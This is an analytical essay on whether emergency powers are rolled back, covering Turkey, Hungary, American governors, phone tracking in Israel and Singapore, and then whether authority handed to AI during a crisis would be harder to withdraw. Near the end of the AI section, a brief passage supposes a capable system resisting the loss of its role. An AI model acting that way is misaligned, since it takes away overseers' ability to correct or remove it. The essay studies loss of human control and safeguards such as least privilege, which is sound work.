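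The association could arise because emergencies help leaders become autocrats. An emergency lets a president rule by decree while claiming to follow the constitution, and Lührmann and Rooney add that even an opposition that wins power has less incentive to restore the old limits while it secures its own position. This would create a ratchet effect, and Turkey fits the argument well. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan ruled by emergency decree, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved a constitution that greatly expanded the president's powers. The emergency ended in July 2018, but within days parliament passed a law that kept some of the emergency powers for three more years.

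But leaders who already want more power could also be declaring emergencies to get it. Hugo Chávez, one of Lührmann and Rooney's examples, won Venezuela's presidency in 1998 on a promise to replace the constitution, months before the legislative emergency of 1999. Erdoğan's government had pressured journalists and judges for years before the coup attempt. The title of the 2019 paper allows for both explanations by calling emergencies a "symptom and accelerator" of autocratization.

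A third possibility is that the same trouble causes both the declared emergency and the democratic decline. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments are more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil when there is also an economic crisis, and economic crises can weaken a democracy by themselves. The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism is more likely to damage democracy through a larger security apparatus and populist politics than through emergency powers. If so, a democracy under terrorist attack might decline about as much without a declared emergency.

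Differences in constitutional rules might help separate these explanations. Governments declare more emergencies where the constitution makes it easy to do so. If emergencies themselves damage democracy, then among similar countries facing similar crises, those with looser rules should suffer more damage. But similar countries are hard to find, because countries that have had a recent coup tend to adopt constitutions that give the executive more emergency power, and they were probably more fragile to begin with.

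For now, a declared emergency is a reasonable warning sign, and in Turkey it gave a president already inclined to rule alone some powers he had lacked. The 75 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of a declaration on its own. Counting declarations also misses leaders who act without them. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Narendra Modi's government in India has used formal emergency powers in opposition-governed states, but it has also issued so many presidential orders by other routes that they amount to undeclared rule by decree. A sunset clause on declared emergencies would not cover those orders.

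## What happened to the powers granted for Covid-19

Most governments took emergency powers against Covid-19 within a few weeks of one another in early 2020. A researcher can therefore list the powers in force that spring and follow them all, including those that lapsed without anyone writing about them, which avoids the selection bias of studying only famous cases. The crisis was also much the same everywhere, so differences in what happened to the powers probably owe more to law and politics than to the crisis itself.

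The comparison still has no baseline of countries without a pandemic. Governments also copied one another in closing down and reopening, so a hundred countries provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests. And six years is a short time in which to look for lasting effects, given that Roosevelt's officials revived the methods of the War Industries Board after more than fourteen years.

### How many emergencies remained

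International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, found in *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) that as many as 93 countries had a state of emergency in March 2020. After 1 July 2020 the average was 51. Some countries that ended a first emergency in mid-2020 declared a second later that year, and a few were on their third or fourth by the Omicron wave, so the drop does not mean that 42 countries gave up their powers for good.

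The count fell even though later waves brought far more infections than the first. Governments may have found that they needed less power than they had taken, but some had also moved their powers into other laws. Germany and Czechia, for example, passed pandemic laws.

The count stops in early 2022. Italy ended its emergency that March, South Africa in April, Thailand in September and the Philippines in July 2023. South Africa moved some rules, such as those on masks, into ordinary health regulations, then repealed them in June 2022. The Thai government had also used its emergency decree to prosecute hundreds of pro-democracy protesters.

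Expiry dates probably helped end these powers. The *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) from Lex-Atlas: Covid-19, a comparative law project, found that most emergency declarations expired automatically, as did a large majority of the statutes passed for the pandemic. Initial terms ranged from 15 days in Portugal to six months in Finland. Courts could still hear challenges to public health measures in all but six of the countries covered.

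Emergency declarations don't capture all the authority governments used, though. Of the 47 jurisdictions that Lex-Atlas: Covid-19 classified, 14 declared no national emergency, including China, Sweden and the United Kingdom. British ministers used a 1984 public health law to close shops and confine people to their homes in England. Most of the temporary powers in a separate Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, but the 1984 law remains, so ministers still have the power to order a lockdown.

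International IDEA found that the strongest democracies and the authoritarian states were the least likely to declare emergencies. It suggests that the strongest democracies could manage with cooperation between parties and capable administrations, while authoritarian governments could restrict people without a declaration. It also warns about laws against misinformation introduced during the pandemic in several countries, including Azerbaijan, Hungary and Russia. A government can use such a law against its critics long after the emergency has ended, but someone counting only the emergencies still in force would conclude that its powers had been fully rolled back.

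### Hungary's change of emergency

Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree from March 2020, at first with no end date. The government gave up the power that June and took it again in November. The Covid-19 emergency ended on 1 June 2022, according to the Hungarian news report *Nyugi van* (444.hu, 2026). But a week earlier, on the day he formed a new government, Orbán had announced another emergency because of the war in Ukraine. Parliament changed the constitution the same day to allow an emergency over a war in a neighbouring country.

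Parliament extended the war emergency several times, most recently until 13 May 2026. 24.hu's *Hat év után véget ért a vészhelyzeti kormányzás* (2026) reports that the government issued more than 170 decrees under it. The pandemic declaration lapsed after about two years, but the power to rule by decree lasted about six, with one gap, so a researcher who followed only the declaration would underestimate how long the government held that power.

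Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Although Magyar wanted to end rule by decree, on election night he asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency to 31 May, to give the new parliament time to deal with the rules that depended on it. The government did not extend it. Instead, the new parliament passed a law at its first sitting, on 9 May, that kept selected decrees. The emergency ended five days later, as Erkul Dayanc (2026) reported in *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war*.

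Some of the measures the new law kept have end dates. Farmers hit by frost or drought can defer loan payments until 30 November, and those affected by foot-and-mouth disease until June 2027. Others became part of ordinary law, including, according to 24.hu, a cap on petrol prices, limits on shops' profit margins, and a police power to temporarily close premises during investigations into organised crime on the site. The law also kept the advertising tax at zero indefinitely, a measure with no obvious connection to the pandemic or the war.

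Most of these measures benefit a large group, such as motorists, shoppers or farmers, who would notice if the measures ended. This fits Higgs's account of constituencies well. The measures are weaker evidence that executive power survived, because a newly elected parliament chose which ones to keep and ministers can no longer add to them by emergency decree.

A separate emergency, the "state of crisis caused by mass migration", dates from 2016, and Magyar's government extended it in September 2026 until the end of the year. Human Rights Watch argues in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions that could justify it no longer exist.

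The Hungarian political scientist Attila Antal describes crisis management as a permanent philosophy of government that took hold well before the pandemic. In *The Impact of Exceptional Governance Measures on Democracy and Legal Systems*, Antal (2025) contrasts it with the Roman dictatorship, in which a dictator had to resign once he finished his task, and his decrees lapsed when he left office. The migration emergency supports his description, since it has outlasted the other two emergencies and a change of government. But Orbán also had a two-thirds majority in parliament and could have passed almost any law he wanted. Emergency rule saved him time and debate, so its length is weaker evidence of the strength of emergency powers than it would be in a country with a stronger opposition.

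### American states that cut their governors' powers

All fifty American governors used emergency powers in 2020, closing businesses, limiting gatherings and suspending rules that hindered hospitals. State legislators responded with more than 750 bills on emergency powers in 2020 and 2021. Schwab, in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, counts fifteen states whose legislatures cut the governor's authority, and a sixteenth, Michigan, where a court did so. These sixteen states have about 43 per cent of the country's population.

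Most of these states left governors with less emergency power than they had before the pandemic, because the legislatures changed laws that governors had relied on for decades. New York may be an exception, because its legislature mainly revoked powers it had granted to Governor Andrew Cuomo for the pandemic. On the other hand, Schwab cites new time limits in Arizona, Virginia and Wyoming, which are not among the fifteen.

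Many of the new laws limit how long a governor can act alone. A declaration now lasts 21 days in Montana, 30 in Kentucky and 90 in Ohio unless the legislature extends it. Other laws forbid particular measures. Fourteen states barred governors from changing firearm rules in an emergency, although no governor had tried to.

Pennsylvania's legislature used constitutional amendments to get around the governor's veto. In 2020 it passed a resolution to end Governor Tom Wolf's Covid-19 disaster declaration but refused to send it to him. The state's supreme court held that the resolution had to go to the governor for approval or veto, much as the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled in *Chadha*. Wolf also vetoed about a dozen bills against his pandemic orders. He could not veto constitutional amendments, which go to the voters once two successive legislatures have approved them. In May 2021 about 52 per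 cent of voters approved amendments that limited disaster declarations to 21 days and let the legislature end them by simple majority. The legislature then ended the Covid-19 declaration.

Emergency powers were easier to reclaim in Kentucky, where a majority of all the members of each chamber can override a veto. In early 2021, the legislature overrode Governor Andy Beshear's vetoes of bills limiting his emergency powers. A lower court blocked parts of the new laws, but the state's supreme court let them take effect that August.

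In October 2020 Michigan's supreme court ruled, four to three along party lines, that a 1945 law gave the governor too much legislative power for an indefinite time. Of about 1,000 lawsuits over pandemic orders nationwide, this was the only one that permanently took away a governor's emergency power.

### Disabling a power and constraining it

Schwab considers these cuts an overcorrection. He distinguishes *structural disablements*, which take away a governor's ability to respond, from *principled constraints*, which hold the governor accountable for the response without stopping it. In his terms, a rule that ends every emergency after 21 days unless legislators vote to extend it is a disablement. A rule that calls the legislature into session after 30 or 60 days is a constraint, because the emergency continues while legislators decide what to do.

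His practical argument is that legislatures are slow. Forty states have part-time legislatures, whose members may be at their other jobs when a declaration expires. In practice, federal disaster aid depends on an active state declaration, so an expiry could delay money as well as orders. He imagines a Montana wildfire that is only 40 per cent contained on the twentieth day, with too few legislators available to vote.

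He also argues that some of the legislatures did not represent most voters. In 2018 Democratic candidates won 54 per cent of the vote for Pennsylvania's legislature but only 46 per cent of the seats. The Republican majority then cut the powers of a Democratic governor elected statewide. Only about 22 per cent of registered voters took part when the amendments passed.

Legislators had written many of the emergency laws for floods and hurricanes, which are over in days or weeks, but governors used them to regulate work, schooling and worship for a year or more. Decisions of that kind normally belong to a legislature, where members from different districts have to argue about who bears the burden. Defenders of the new laws say that long restrictions need the legislature's explicit approval to be legitimate. Schwab accepts that much of the concern was well founded, but objects that the new votes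 only let legislators continue or end an emergency, and says they should be able to amend individual orders.

That reply is persuasive about the design of the votes, and British MPs faced the same difficulty with orders renewing the terrorism laws. His prediction of harm has less support. The Montana fire is hypothetical, and he leaves measuring the actual effects to future research. Legislators who resented a mask order might readily extend a tornado emergency. Kentucky has had deadly tornadoes and floods since its limits took effect, so a researcher could already check whether a declaration lapsed while people still needed help.

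The argument about representation also applies better to some states than to others. In Ohio, where the legislature overrode a governor of its own party, Republicans had won 55 per cent of the vote in 2020, though they held a much larger share of the seats. Voters sided with the legislature in Idaho, where they approved an amendment that lets it call itself into session, but rejected similar proposals in Arkansas and Kentucky. Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, is also writing partly about a dispute that his own state's executive lost.

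His distinction is useful even to someone who doubts his conclusion. Two laws that reduce a governor's formal authority by the same amount can have very different effects in the next disaster, depending on what happens if nobody votes.

### Phone tracking in Israel and Singapore

Surveillance is a harder test than business closures, because most people do not notice it and an agency can keep the equipment after its permission ends. In March 2020 Israel's government authorised its domestic security service, the Shin Bet, to use phone location data to find people who had been near someone infected. The Supreme Court ruled in April that the government needed a statute to continue the tracking. It stopped in June, but the Knesset authorised it in July as cases rose.

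In March 2021 the court limited the tracking to people who did not cooperate with ordinary contact tracers, and the tracking soon stopped. When the Omicron variant appeared that November, the government revived it by emergency regulation within days, then let it lapse in early December. The revival was quick because the Shin Bet had been collecting phone data for counter-terrorism since long before the pandemic, and still had the data and the staff. Compared with 2019, the rollback was close to complete, since the agency went back to its earlier task, though the experience of using the system on the general public remains.

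Singapore's government introduced TraceTogether in March 2020. The phone app, and later a small token, recorded which other users had been nearby, and ministers told the public that only contact tracers would use the data. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain it under the ordinary criminal procedure law, and that they had already used it in a murder investigation. After public criticism, parliament passed a law in February that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

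The government stopped requiring TraceTogether in 2022, shut it down in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for records connected with the murder case. As Higgs's theory predicts, the programme acquired a second use within a year, but it still ended. The police might have wanted to keep it, but they depended on millions of people carrying a device that most no longer had a reason to carry. The Shin Bet's system needed no such cooperation, so it would be easier to bring back.

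### The ratchet thesis after the pandemic

Evidence from the pandemic strongly supports Posner and Vermeule's case against a general legal ratchet. More than a dozen American governors have less emergency authority than they had in 2019. Some of these cuts will be hard to undo. In Pennsylvania, for example, restoring the governor's old powers would require another constitutional amendment.

Higgs's thesis is about government as a whole, so the American cuts are weaker evidence against it. Kentucky's laws moved decisions from the governor to the legislature, but the state can still close a business if legislators agree. Amendments in Texas and Louisiana that protect religious services, by contrast, reduced what the state may do. Some other lasting changes loosened regulation. Governors had let health workers perform tasks outside their usual licences, and several legislatures later wrote wider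 permissions into law.

Court precedent, the legacy Higgs considers most important, both supports and limits future emergency powers. State courts mostly upheld governors' orders, and a future governor can cite those rulings. But the U.S. Supreme Court blocked several limits on worship from November 2020, and those decisions will restrain the next governor who wants to close churches.

Both views must also account for who bore the restrictions. Like wartime rationing, lockdowns affected nearly everyone, including legislators and their families. The quick end of most pandemic powers is therefore a poor guide to how long sanctions or detention without trial, which affect fewer people, will last.

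## Would authority given to AI be harder or easier to withdraw?

In the past, presidents, ministers and police forces held emergency powers, and some fought to keep them. Authority given to an AI system might be easier to withdraw because the system holds no office, or harder because it can work faster than people can follow.

Suppose a storm blacks out a country. The company that runs the national grid already has an AI system that recommends how much each power station should produce, and a dispatcher approves every instruction. To restore supply quickly, the duty director lets the system send instructions without a dispatcher's approval and cut off customers when demand exceeds supply. Nobody sets an end date. Six months later the grid is stable, and the company has to decide whether to take the authority back.

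### Replacing a model and ending automation

The company could replace the model with another supplier's and leave the new one in full control. It could keep automated dispatch but require a person to approve every disconnection. Or it could return the whole job to its staff. People who expect withdrawal to be easy are often thinking of replacing the model, while people who expect it to be hard are often thinking of ending automation. Both can therefore be right about the same grid.

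Regulators can take authority away from one company's AI system without returning the task to humans, as happened with self-driving cars. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo largely because it lost its licence. Cruise later closed its robotaxi business, but Waymo's cars continued to drive themselves.

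Some automation would remain even if staff took back control of dispatch. Grids have long had relays that automatically disconnect customers when supply falls too far below demand. These relays follow fixed rules that engineers can check in advance, so relying on them again would still reduce the AI system's authority.

### The case that it would be harder

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces human work in each. The argument is about slow change rather than emergencies, but most of its premises also apply to the grid.

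The system may now do the job better than the staff did. If it has wasted less fuel and caused fewer outages, a manager who takes dispatch back will have to justify a worse service. But the repaired lines or mild weather may explain six months of good results. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from the doctors. A dispatch system that relied on experienced dispatchers in a similar way would get worse once they left.

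A short record also says little about rare failures. Suppose the staff make 20 mistakes a year, each of which cuts off 1,000 homes for an hour, a loss of 20,000 home-hours. The system makes only two such mistakes, but each year it also has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off a million homes for five hours. Its expected loss is

2 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 5,000,000 = 502,000 home-hours a year

That is about 25 times the staff's loss. But the chance of seeing the large failure within six months is about 5 per cent, so the system would probably look ten times better than the staff. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have proposed that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. After several years of such measurements, the company might still find that the system is better.

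Competition could keep the system in place even if managers distrusted it. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that keep people in charge to lose ground to those that don't, so each has a reason to leave AI in control. The grid company has no domestic rival, so any pressure on it would be indirect. For example, factories might move to a neighbouring country where automated dispatch had made electricity cheaper.

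Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have long competed at the expense of safety, as they did with American steamboats, mines and meatpacking, and that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety. They admit that this has worked badly for social media, where harms are hard to trace to their causes. A wrongful disconnection would be easy to trace, but slightly higher bills over several years would not. Their analysis excludes military AI, so their reply does not cover rival armed forces, which might be especially reluctant to give up an advantage.

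Another objection to the competition premise is that it assumes AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as one of their shared assumptions. If progress stalled, a country that returned dispatch to people would fall behind by a fixed amount, which it might be willing to accept, instead of falling further behind every year.

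The speed of the decisions creates a different obstacle, because the company may change the grid to suit the system. Suppose that the dispatchers controlled 60 power stations before the blackout, and that in the six months since, the company has connected 40,000 home batteries because software can coordinate them. Dispatchers could not direct each battery, so to return to the old arrangement the company would have to disconnect the batteries or control them in large groups.

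Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real tasks need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in control of the whole. The grid company could do the same with its batteries. If the system cuts off a district twelve times a month, a person could also review each disconnection in advance, provided there are a few minutes to spare. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices, regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading. A grid can't be paused in the same way, because that would cause another blackout.

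The staff may also have lost the skill to dispatch power themselves, so the company could have the right to take over but not the ability. Sahoo (2026) develops this idea furthest in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagining governments that rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work. Each crisis uses up emergency funds and draws experts away from long-term planning. The government then delegates more, and eventually rebuilding its own capacity costs more than it will pay. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls too low to recover in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people can formally contest the decisions.

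Those figures come from a stylised model, so they show what follows from its assumptions and are not evidence about real institutions. Sahoo also proposes remedies, including protected budgets and decisions that only people may make, so even this version of the argument allows for prevention. The grid company could similarly keep paying a team of dispatchers it rarely needed, though its accountants would have good reason to question the expense every year.

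There may also be nothing to repeal. The duty director gave the permission by telephone during the blackout, and the company's rulebook still says that a dispatcher approves every instruction. The permission has no expiry date to force a discussion, as the PATRIOT Act's did in 2015. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people can keep formal authority of this kind long after they have lost real control, which makes the loss hard to see.

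Software does leave records, however. An auditor could list every account with permission to disconnect customers and find out when each one received it. It would be harder to trace how a minister gradually came to defer to an adviser. But the list would show only formal authority, and the system might keep its authority in practice even if the company restored the approval step.

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that institutions serve people partly because they need people to take part in them. A company that depends on dispatchers has to take some account of them, and a dispatcher can refuse to cut off a hospital. If a machine does the work, that check disappears. This argument qualifies Posner and Vermeule's point that people have won rights when a government needed their help in war. If governments came to need less help in a crisis, people would have less to bargain with afterwards.

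This argument is about a whole society, though, and applies only weakly to one grid. Even if a few dozen dispatchers lost their bargaining power, millions of customers could still vote and complain about power cuts. The problem would be much more serious if governments also automated taxation, policing and defence.

Finally, the supplier may lobby to keep the arrangement, as makers of other emergency programmes have done, and a capable system might resist losing its role. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that continued operation or extra resources could help a system complete its task even if it desired neither. They add that this does not mean every capable system would resist intervention. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to catch dangerous behaviour early, because a system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. That is reasonable in normal times,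 but a company might skip the minor tasks during a blackout.

### The case that it would be easier

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, so companies, regulators and users have many opportunities to intervene, however capable the models become. They believe that people can control AI systems without first solving *alignment* (making a system's aims match those of its developers or users), and that controlling them "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

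The simplest argument that authority given to AI would be easier to withdraw is that no vote is needed. The grid company's managers can remove the system's permissions in a few minutes, while Congress may have to override a president's veto to end emergency powers.

This is true only if the company granted the authority itself. If the government ordered automated dispatch under an emergency law, the company would have to wait for the government to lift the order. Even when the managers can act quickly, they may hesitate because they fear blame, as legislators do when a security law comes up for renewal.

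In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss government powers over AI companies. They warn that governments may restrict each new technology in turn and end up with "a permanent expansion of government powers". In one of their examples, American courts and officials eventually removed most of the government's controls on encryption software. In another, the country accepted wider surveillance by the FBI after terrorists began to use dynamite. A government could therefore find it easy to switch off an AI system and still keep the emergency powers it had used to regulate that system.

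Software also has no position to defend. A dismissed official can sue, strike or leak documents, and a general who loses his command may keep the loyalty of his soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI systems under effective control form no independent power base, though this applies only while that control lasts. The software has no legal rights, but its supplier is a company with a contract and lawyers, and can object in court.

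Engineers can make withdrawal easier by limiting a system before anything goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *least privilege*, the security principle that a program should have access only to what its task requires. The grid company could let the system adjust power stations but not disconnect customers, or let it disconnect homes but not hospitals. A circuit breaker could return the grid to fixed rules if the system cut off more than, say, 50,000 homes in an hour. The company could also prefer actions it can reverse, although a ten-minute outage that does little harm to most households may endanger someone on a ventilator.

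These measures are familiar from other software, which makes them credible. But the company has to choose them when it most wants speed, and in the example it gave the system both powers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that requiring a person to approve every action, a popular safeguard, works badly because the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring and intervention when something looks wrong. So even on their view, the company would probably not go back to approving every instruction. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, much as factory workers now supervise machines. They would call that human control, although the system would still do the dispatching.

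Developers also release new AI models every few months and withdraw the old ones, so no single model is likely to hold authority for as long as the American state of emergency over Iran, which has lasted for decades. Contracts expire too, and the company then has to sign a new one, much as a legislature has to renew a law with a sunset clause.

But a new model can inherit every permission of the old one. When OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT in August 2025, hundreds of millions of people went on using the service, and complaints led the company to restore the older model for paying customers within days. Changing models frequently could even make withdrawal harder, because each upgrade looks like a technical matter and nobody asks whether a machine should be doing the job. Contracts provide a better opportunity to ask, provided the customer has a realistic alternative. Narayanan and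 Akash Kapur warn of "Enterprise Lock-in" in the title of a July 2026 essay, listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*. The term means that business customers may find it too costly to leave a supplier.

Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that American air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks of failing to modernise. They use this example to show how slowly institutions take up new tools, but it also shows how long an institution can keep a tool after people have recognised its faults. If grids are like air traffic control, companies will be slow to automate dispatch and slow to undo it, and an emergency might speed up only the automation.

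### Whether people abandon systems that make mistakes

The last argument that AI authority would be easier to withdraw comes from psychology. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with a bonus for accuracy. In some experiments, the forecasts used application data to predict how well business students would perform. Participants who had first watched the model make imperfect forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People seemed to lose confidence in a model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

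If this applied to the grid, one conspicuous error, such as cutting off a hospital, might lead managers and the public to demand that people take over again, even if human dispatchers had made worse mistakes. Distrust could then end the automation of a task that the system did well, which is the opposite of a ratchet effect.

Later experiments make the effect look less dependable. In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A grid company could therefore calm its critics with an override button that dispatchers hardly ever used, leaving the system in effective control. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Benedikt Berger and colleagues, in *Watch Me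 Improve* (2021), found no difference in how much people relied on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. A difference appeared once people had seen both make errors, but it disappeared if the adviser visibly learned from experience. A supplier that announced a fix after the hospital error might regain much of the lost trust.

Participants in the experiments could also reject the model and risk only a smaller bonus, and a human forecast was always available. The grid company, by contrast, might have no experienced dispatchers left to take over. Dispatchers who see the system's daily mistakes may distrust it but lack the authority to remove it, which belongs to directors who see the annual savings. Some errors are also hard to notice. If the system disconnects a district as a precaution, nobody can easily tell whether that was necessary. Even after a visible mistake, the company may only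 buy a different model instead of returning control to people.

### What each side would expect to see

The table lists observations that would favour each side, for the grid company and others like it.

| Disputed point | Would favour "harder" | Would favour "easier" |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Over several years, grids that return to human dispatch have clearly more outages | Their records are about equal, or automated grids have rare but much larger failures |
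| Competition | Industry moves away from countries that restore human control | Regulators set a common rule and operators keep to it |
| Speed | Staff cannot run the grid even with simple automatic tools | Staff with such tools run it for a week without extra outages |
| Skill | Operators want to take over but cannot find or train enough dispatchers | Operators rebuild a competent team within months |
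| Unwritten authority | Auditors cannot establish who decides on disconnections in practice | Auditors find the delegated decisions and managers withdraw them |
| Power to revoke | Managers may switch the system off but leave it on long after the crisis | Managers regularly withdraw emergency permissions once supply is stable |
| Limits set in advance | Operators remove the limits in a crisis and do not restore them | The limits stay in place during the crisis |
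| New models and contracts | Each new model inherits the old permissions without review | Operators reconsider the permissions at each renewal and sometimes end them |
| Reaction to errors | After a serious error, operators repair or replace the model | After a serious error, operators return the decision to people |

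## Automated systems given more authority in a crisis, and what followed

No grid company is known to have handed dispatch to software during a blackout and then tried to take it back. The nearest evidence comes from organisations that gave software more authority because a crisis had left them short of people or time. Two well-documented cases come from the Covid-19 pandemic: YouTube's removal of videos and the grading of school-leavers in England. There are also military cases, but much of what happened in them is secret.

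### YouTube's video removals

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and people to judge them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. In March 2020 the company sent reviewers home and lost much of its capacity to check. It decided to let the software remove videos without review and accept more mistakes, because removing only what the remaining reviewers had time to judge would have left more harmful videos online. For violent extremism and child safety it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

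To limit the damage, the company mostly stopped issuing strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, because three strikes in 90 days close a channel. It also assigned more staff to appeals.

| | October–December 2019 | April–June 2020 | A quarter published by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Removals appealed | 109,000 | 325,000 | 482,000 |
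| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | 161,000 | 72,000 |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 22% | 50% | 15% |

YouTube is the original source of all these figures. Tubefilter (2020) reported those for 2019, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the appeals and reinstatements for the spring of 2020. The latest column comes from Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* and *Appeals*.

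Removals in the spring of 2020 were almost double those at the end of 2019, but only 27 per cent higher than in the same months a year earlier, for which Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives a total of just under 9 million. The number of removals also depends on how much spam and abuse people upload. The success rate of appeals is better evidence that something changed, since it doubled from 25 to 50 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2020. The 2019 figures are less certain because Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a later correction to them.

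The 50 per cent success rate of appeals cannot be applied to all removals, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3 per cent of them and probably did so more often when they had a good case. But many people whose videos the software wrongly removed may not have appealed. If only one in ten did, the 161,000 reinstatements would imply 1.6 million wrongful removals, or about 14 per cent of the total.

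In August 2020 YouTube said it was sending returning reviewers to the areas where they mattered most. By September it was bringing back more human moderators, as YouGov noted, citing the Financial Times. Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, said that machines lacked people's understanding of cultural context. YouTube therefore began withdrawing the automated systems' added authority within about six months, without an order from a court or legislature. Reviewers were becoming available again, and the appeals had shown the drawbacks of working without them.

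It is harder to establish how much authority the software has now. In the spring of 2020 it was the first to detect 95 per cent of removed videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). In the quarterly figures published by March 2025, the share was about 96.5 per cent. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) gives figures that work out at 98.8 per cent for YouTube's actions in the European Union in the first half of 2025, though those actions include more than video removals.

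These percentages all measure who found the material, but effective authority depends on who decided to remove it. According to Google's European report, moderators may review what the software flags, and in some cases the software acts alone, but the report does not give the proportions. TikTok does publish such a figure. According to *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, a trade report from Mobile Marketing Reads, TikTok's software acted on 93.8 per cent of violating content in the EU in late 2025 before any person had reviewed it.

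The fall in the share of appeals that succeeded, from 50 to 15 per cent, could reflect the return of human review, better software, or more appeals by people with weak cases. YouTube could have people judge the videos its software picked out, but it could not have handed detection back to them. Users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or 720,000 hours a day, and watching all of it once would take 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

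### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England, including A-levels, which largely decide who goes to which university. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised that socially distanced exams would be best. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed it to produce grades from teachers' assessments without letting results rise much above the previous year's. Ofqual did this with a statistical model, which was not AI in today's sense.

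Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. The model then predicted how many of each grade a school should get, based on the school's past results in the subject and how well that year's students had done in earlier exams, and assigned those grades in rank order. Suppose a chemistry teacher thought six students in a class of twenty deserved an A, but the model predicted only three. The students ranked fourth to sixth would get a B, even if their work merited an A.

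Ofqual did not simply accept the teachers' grades because they would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some teachers were also more generous than others, so a student's grade would have depended partly on the school.

Schools released the A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades and raised 2.2 per cent, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Most students took several subjects, so the share of students with at least one lowered grade was higher. The same analysis implies that it was about two thirds, or 184,000 of 275,000 students.

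The Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) replied that 96 per cent of grades matched the teacher's or differed by only one grade. That was accurate, but a student could lose a university place over a single grade. Students protested, and on 17 August, four days after the results, the government and Ofqual dropped the model. Each student received the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had used similar models and also reissued their grades.

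The model's errors were unusually easy to see. Hundreds of thousands of students received their grades on the same morning, and their teachers could compare them with the grades the teachers had proposed. Ofqual had expected the model to get some grades badly wrong, especially for bright students at schools with poor past results, and had planned to correct them on appeal. But universities were filling places that week, so a slow appeal was of little use. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020), Taylor conceded that relying on appeals put a burden on teachers and left students uncertain.

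The reversal was also quick because Ofqual already had human-assigned grades it could use instead. Schools had submitted one for every student in June, as an input to the model. If Ofqual had asked only for rankings, which the model mostly used, it would have had to collect grades from thousands of schools during the holidays.

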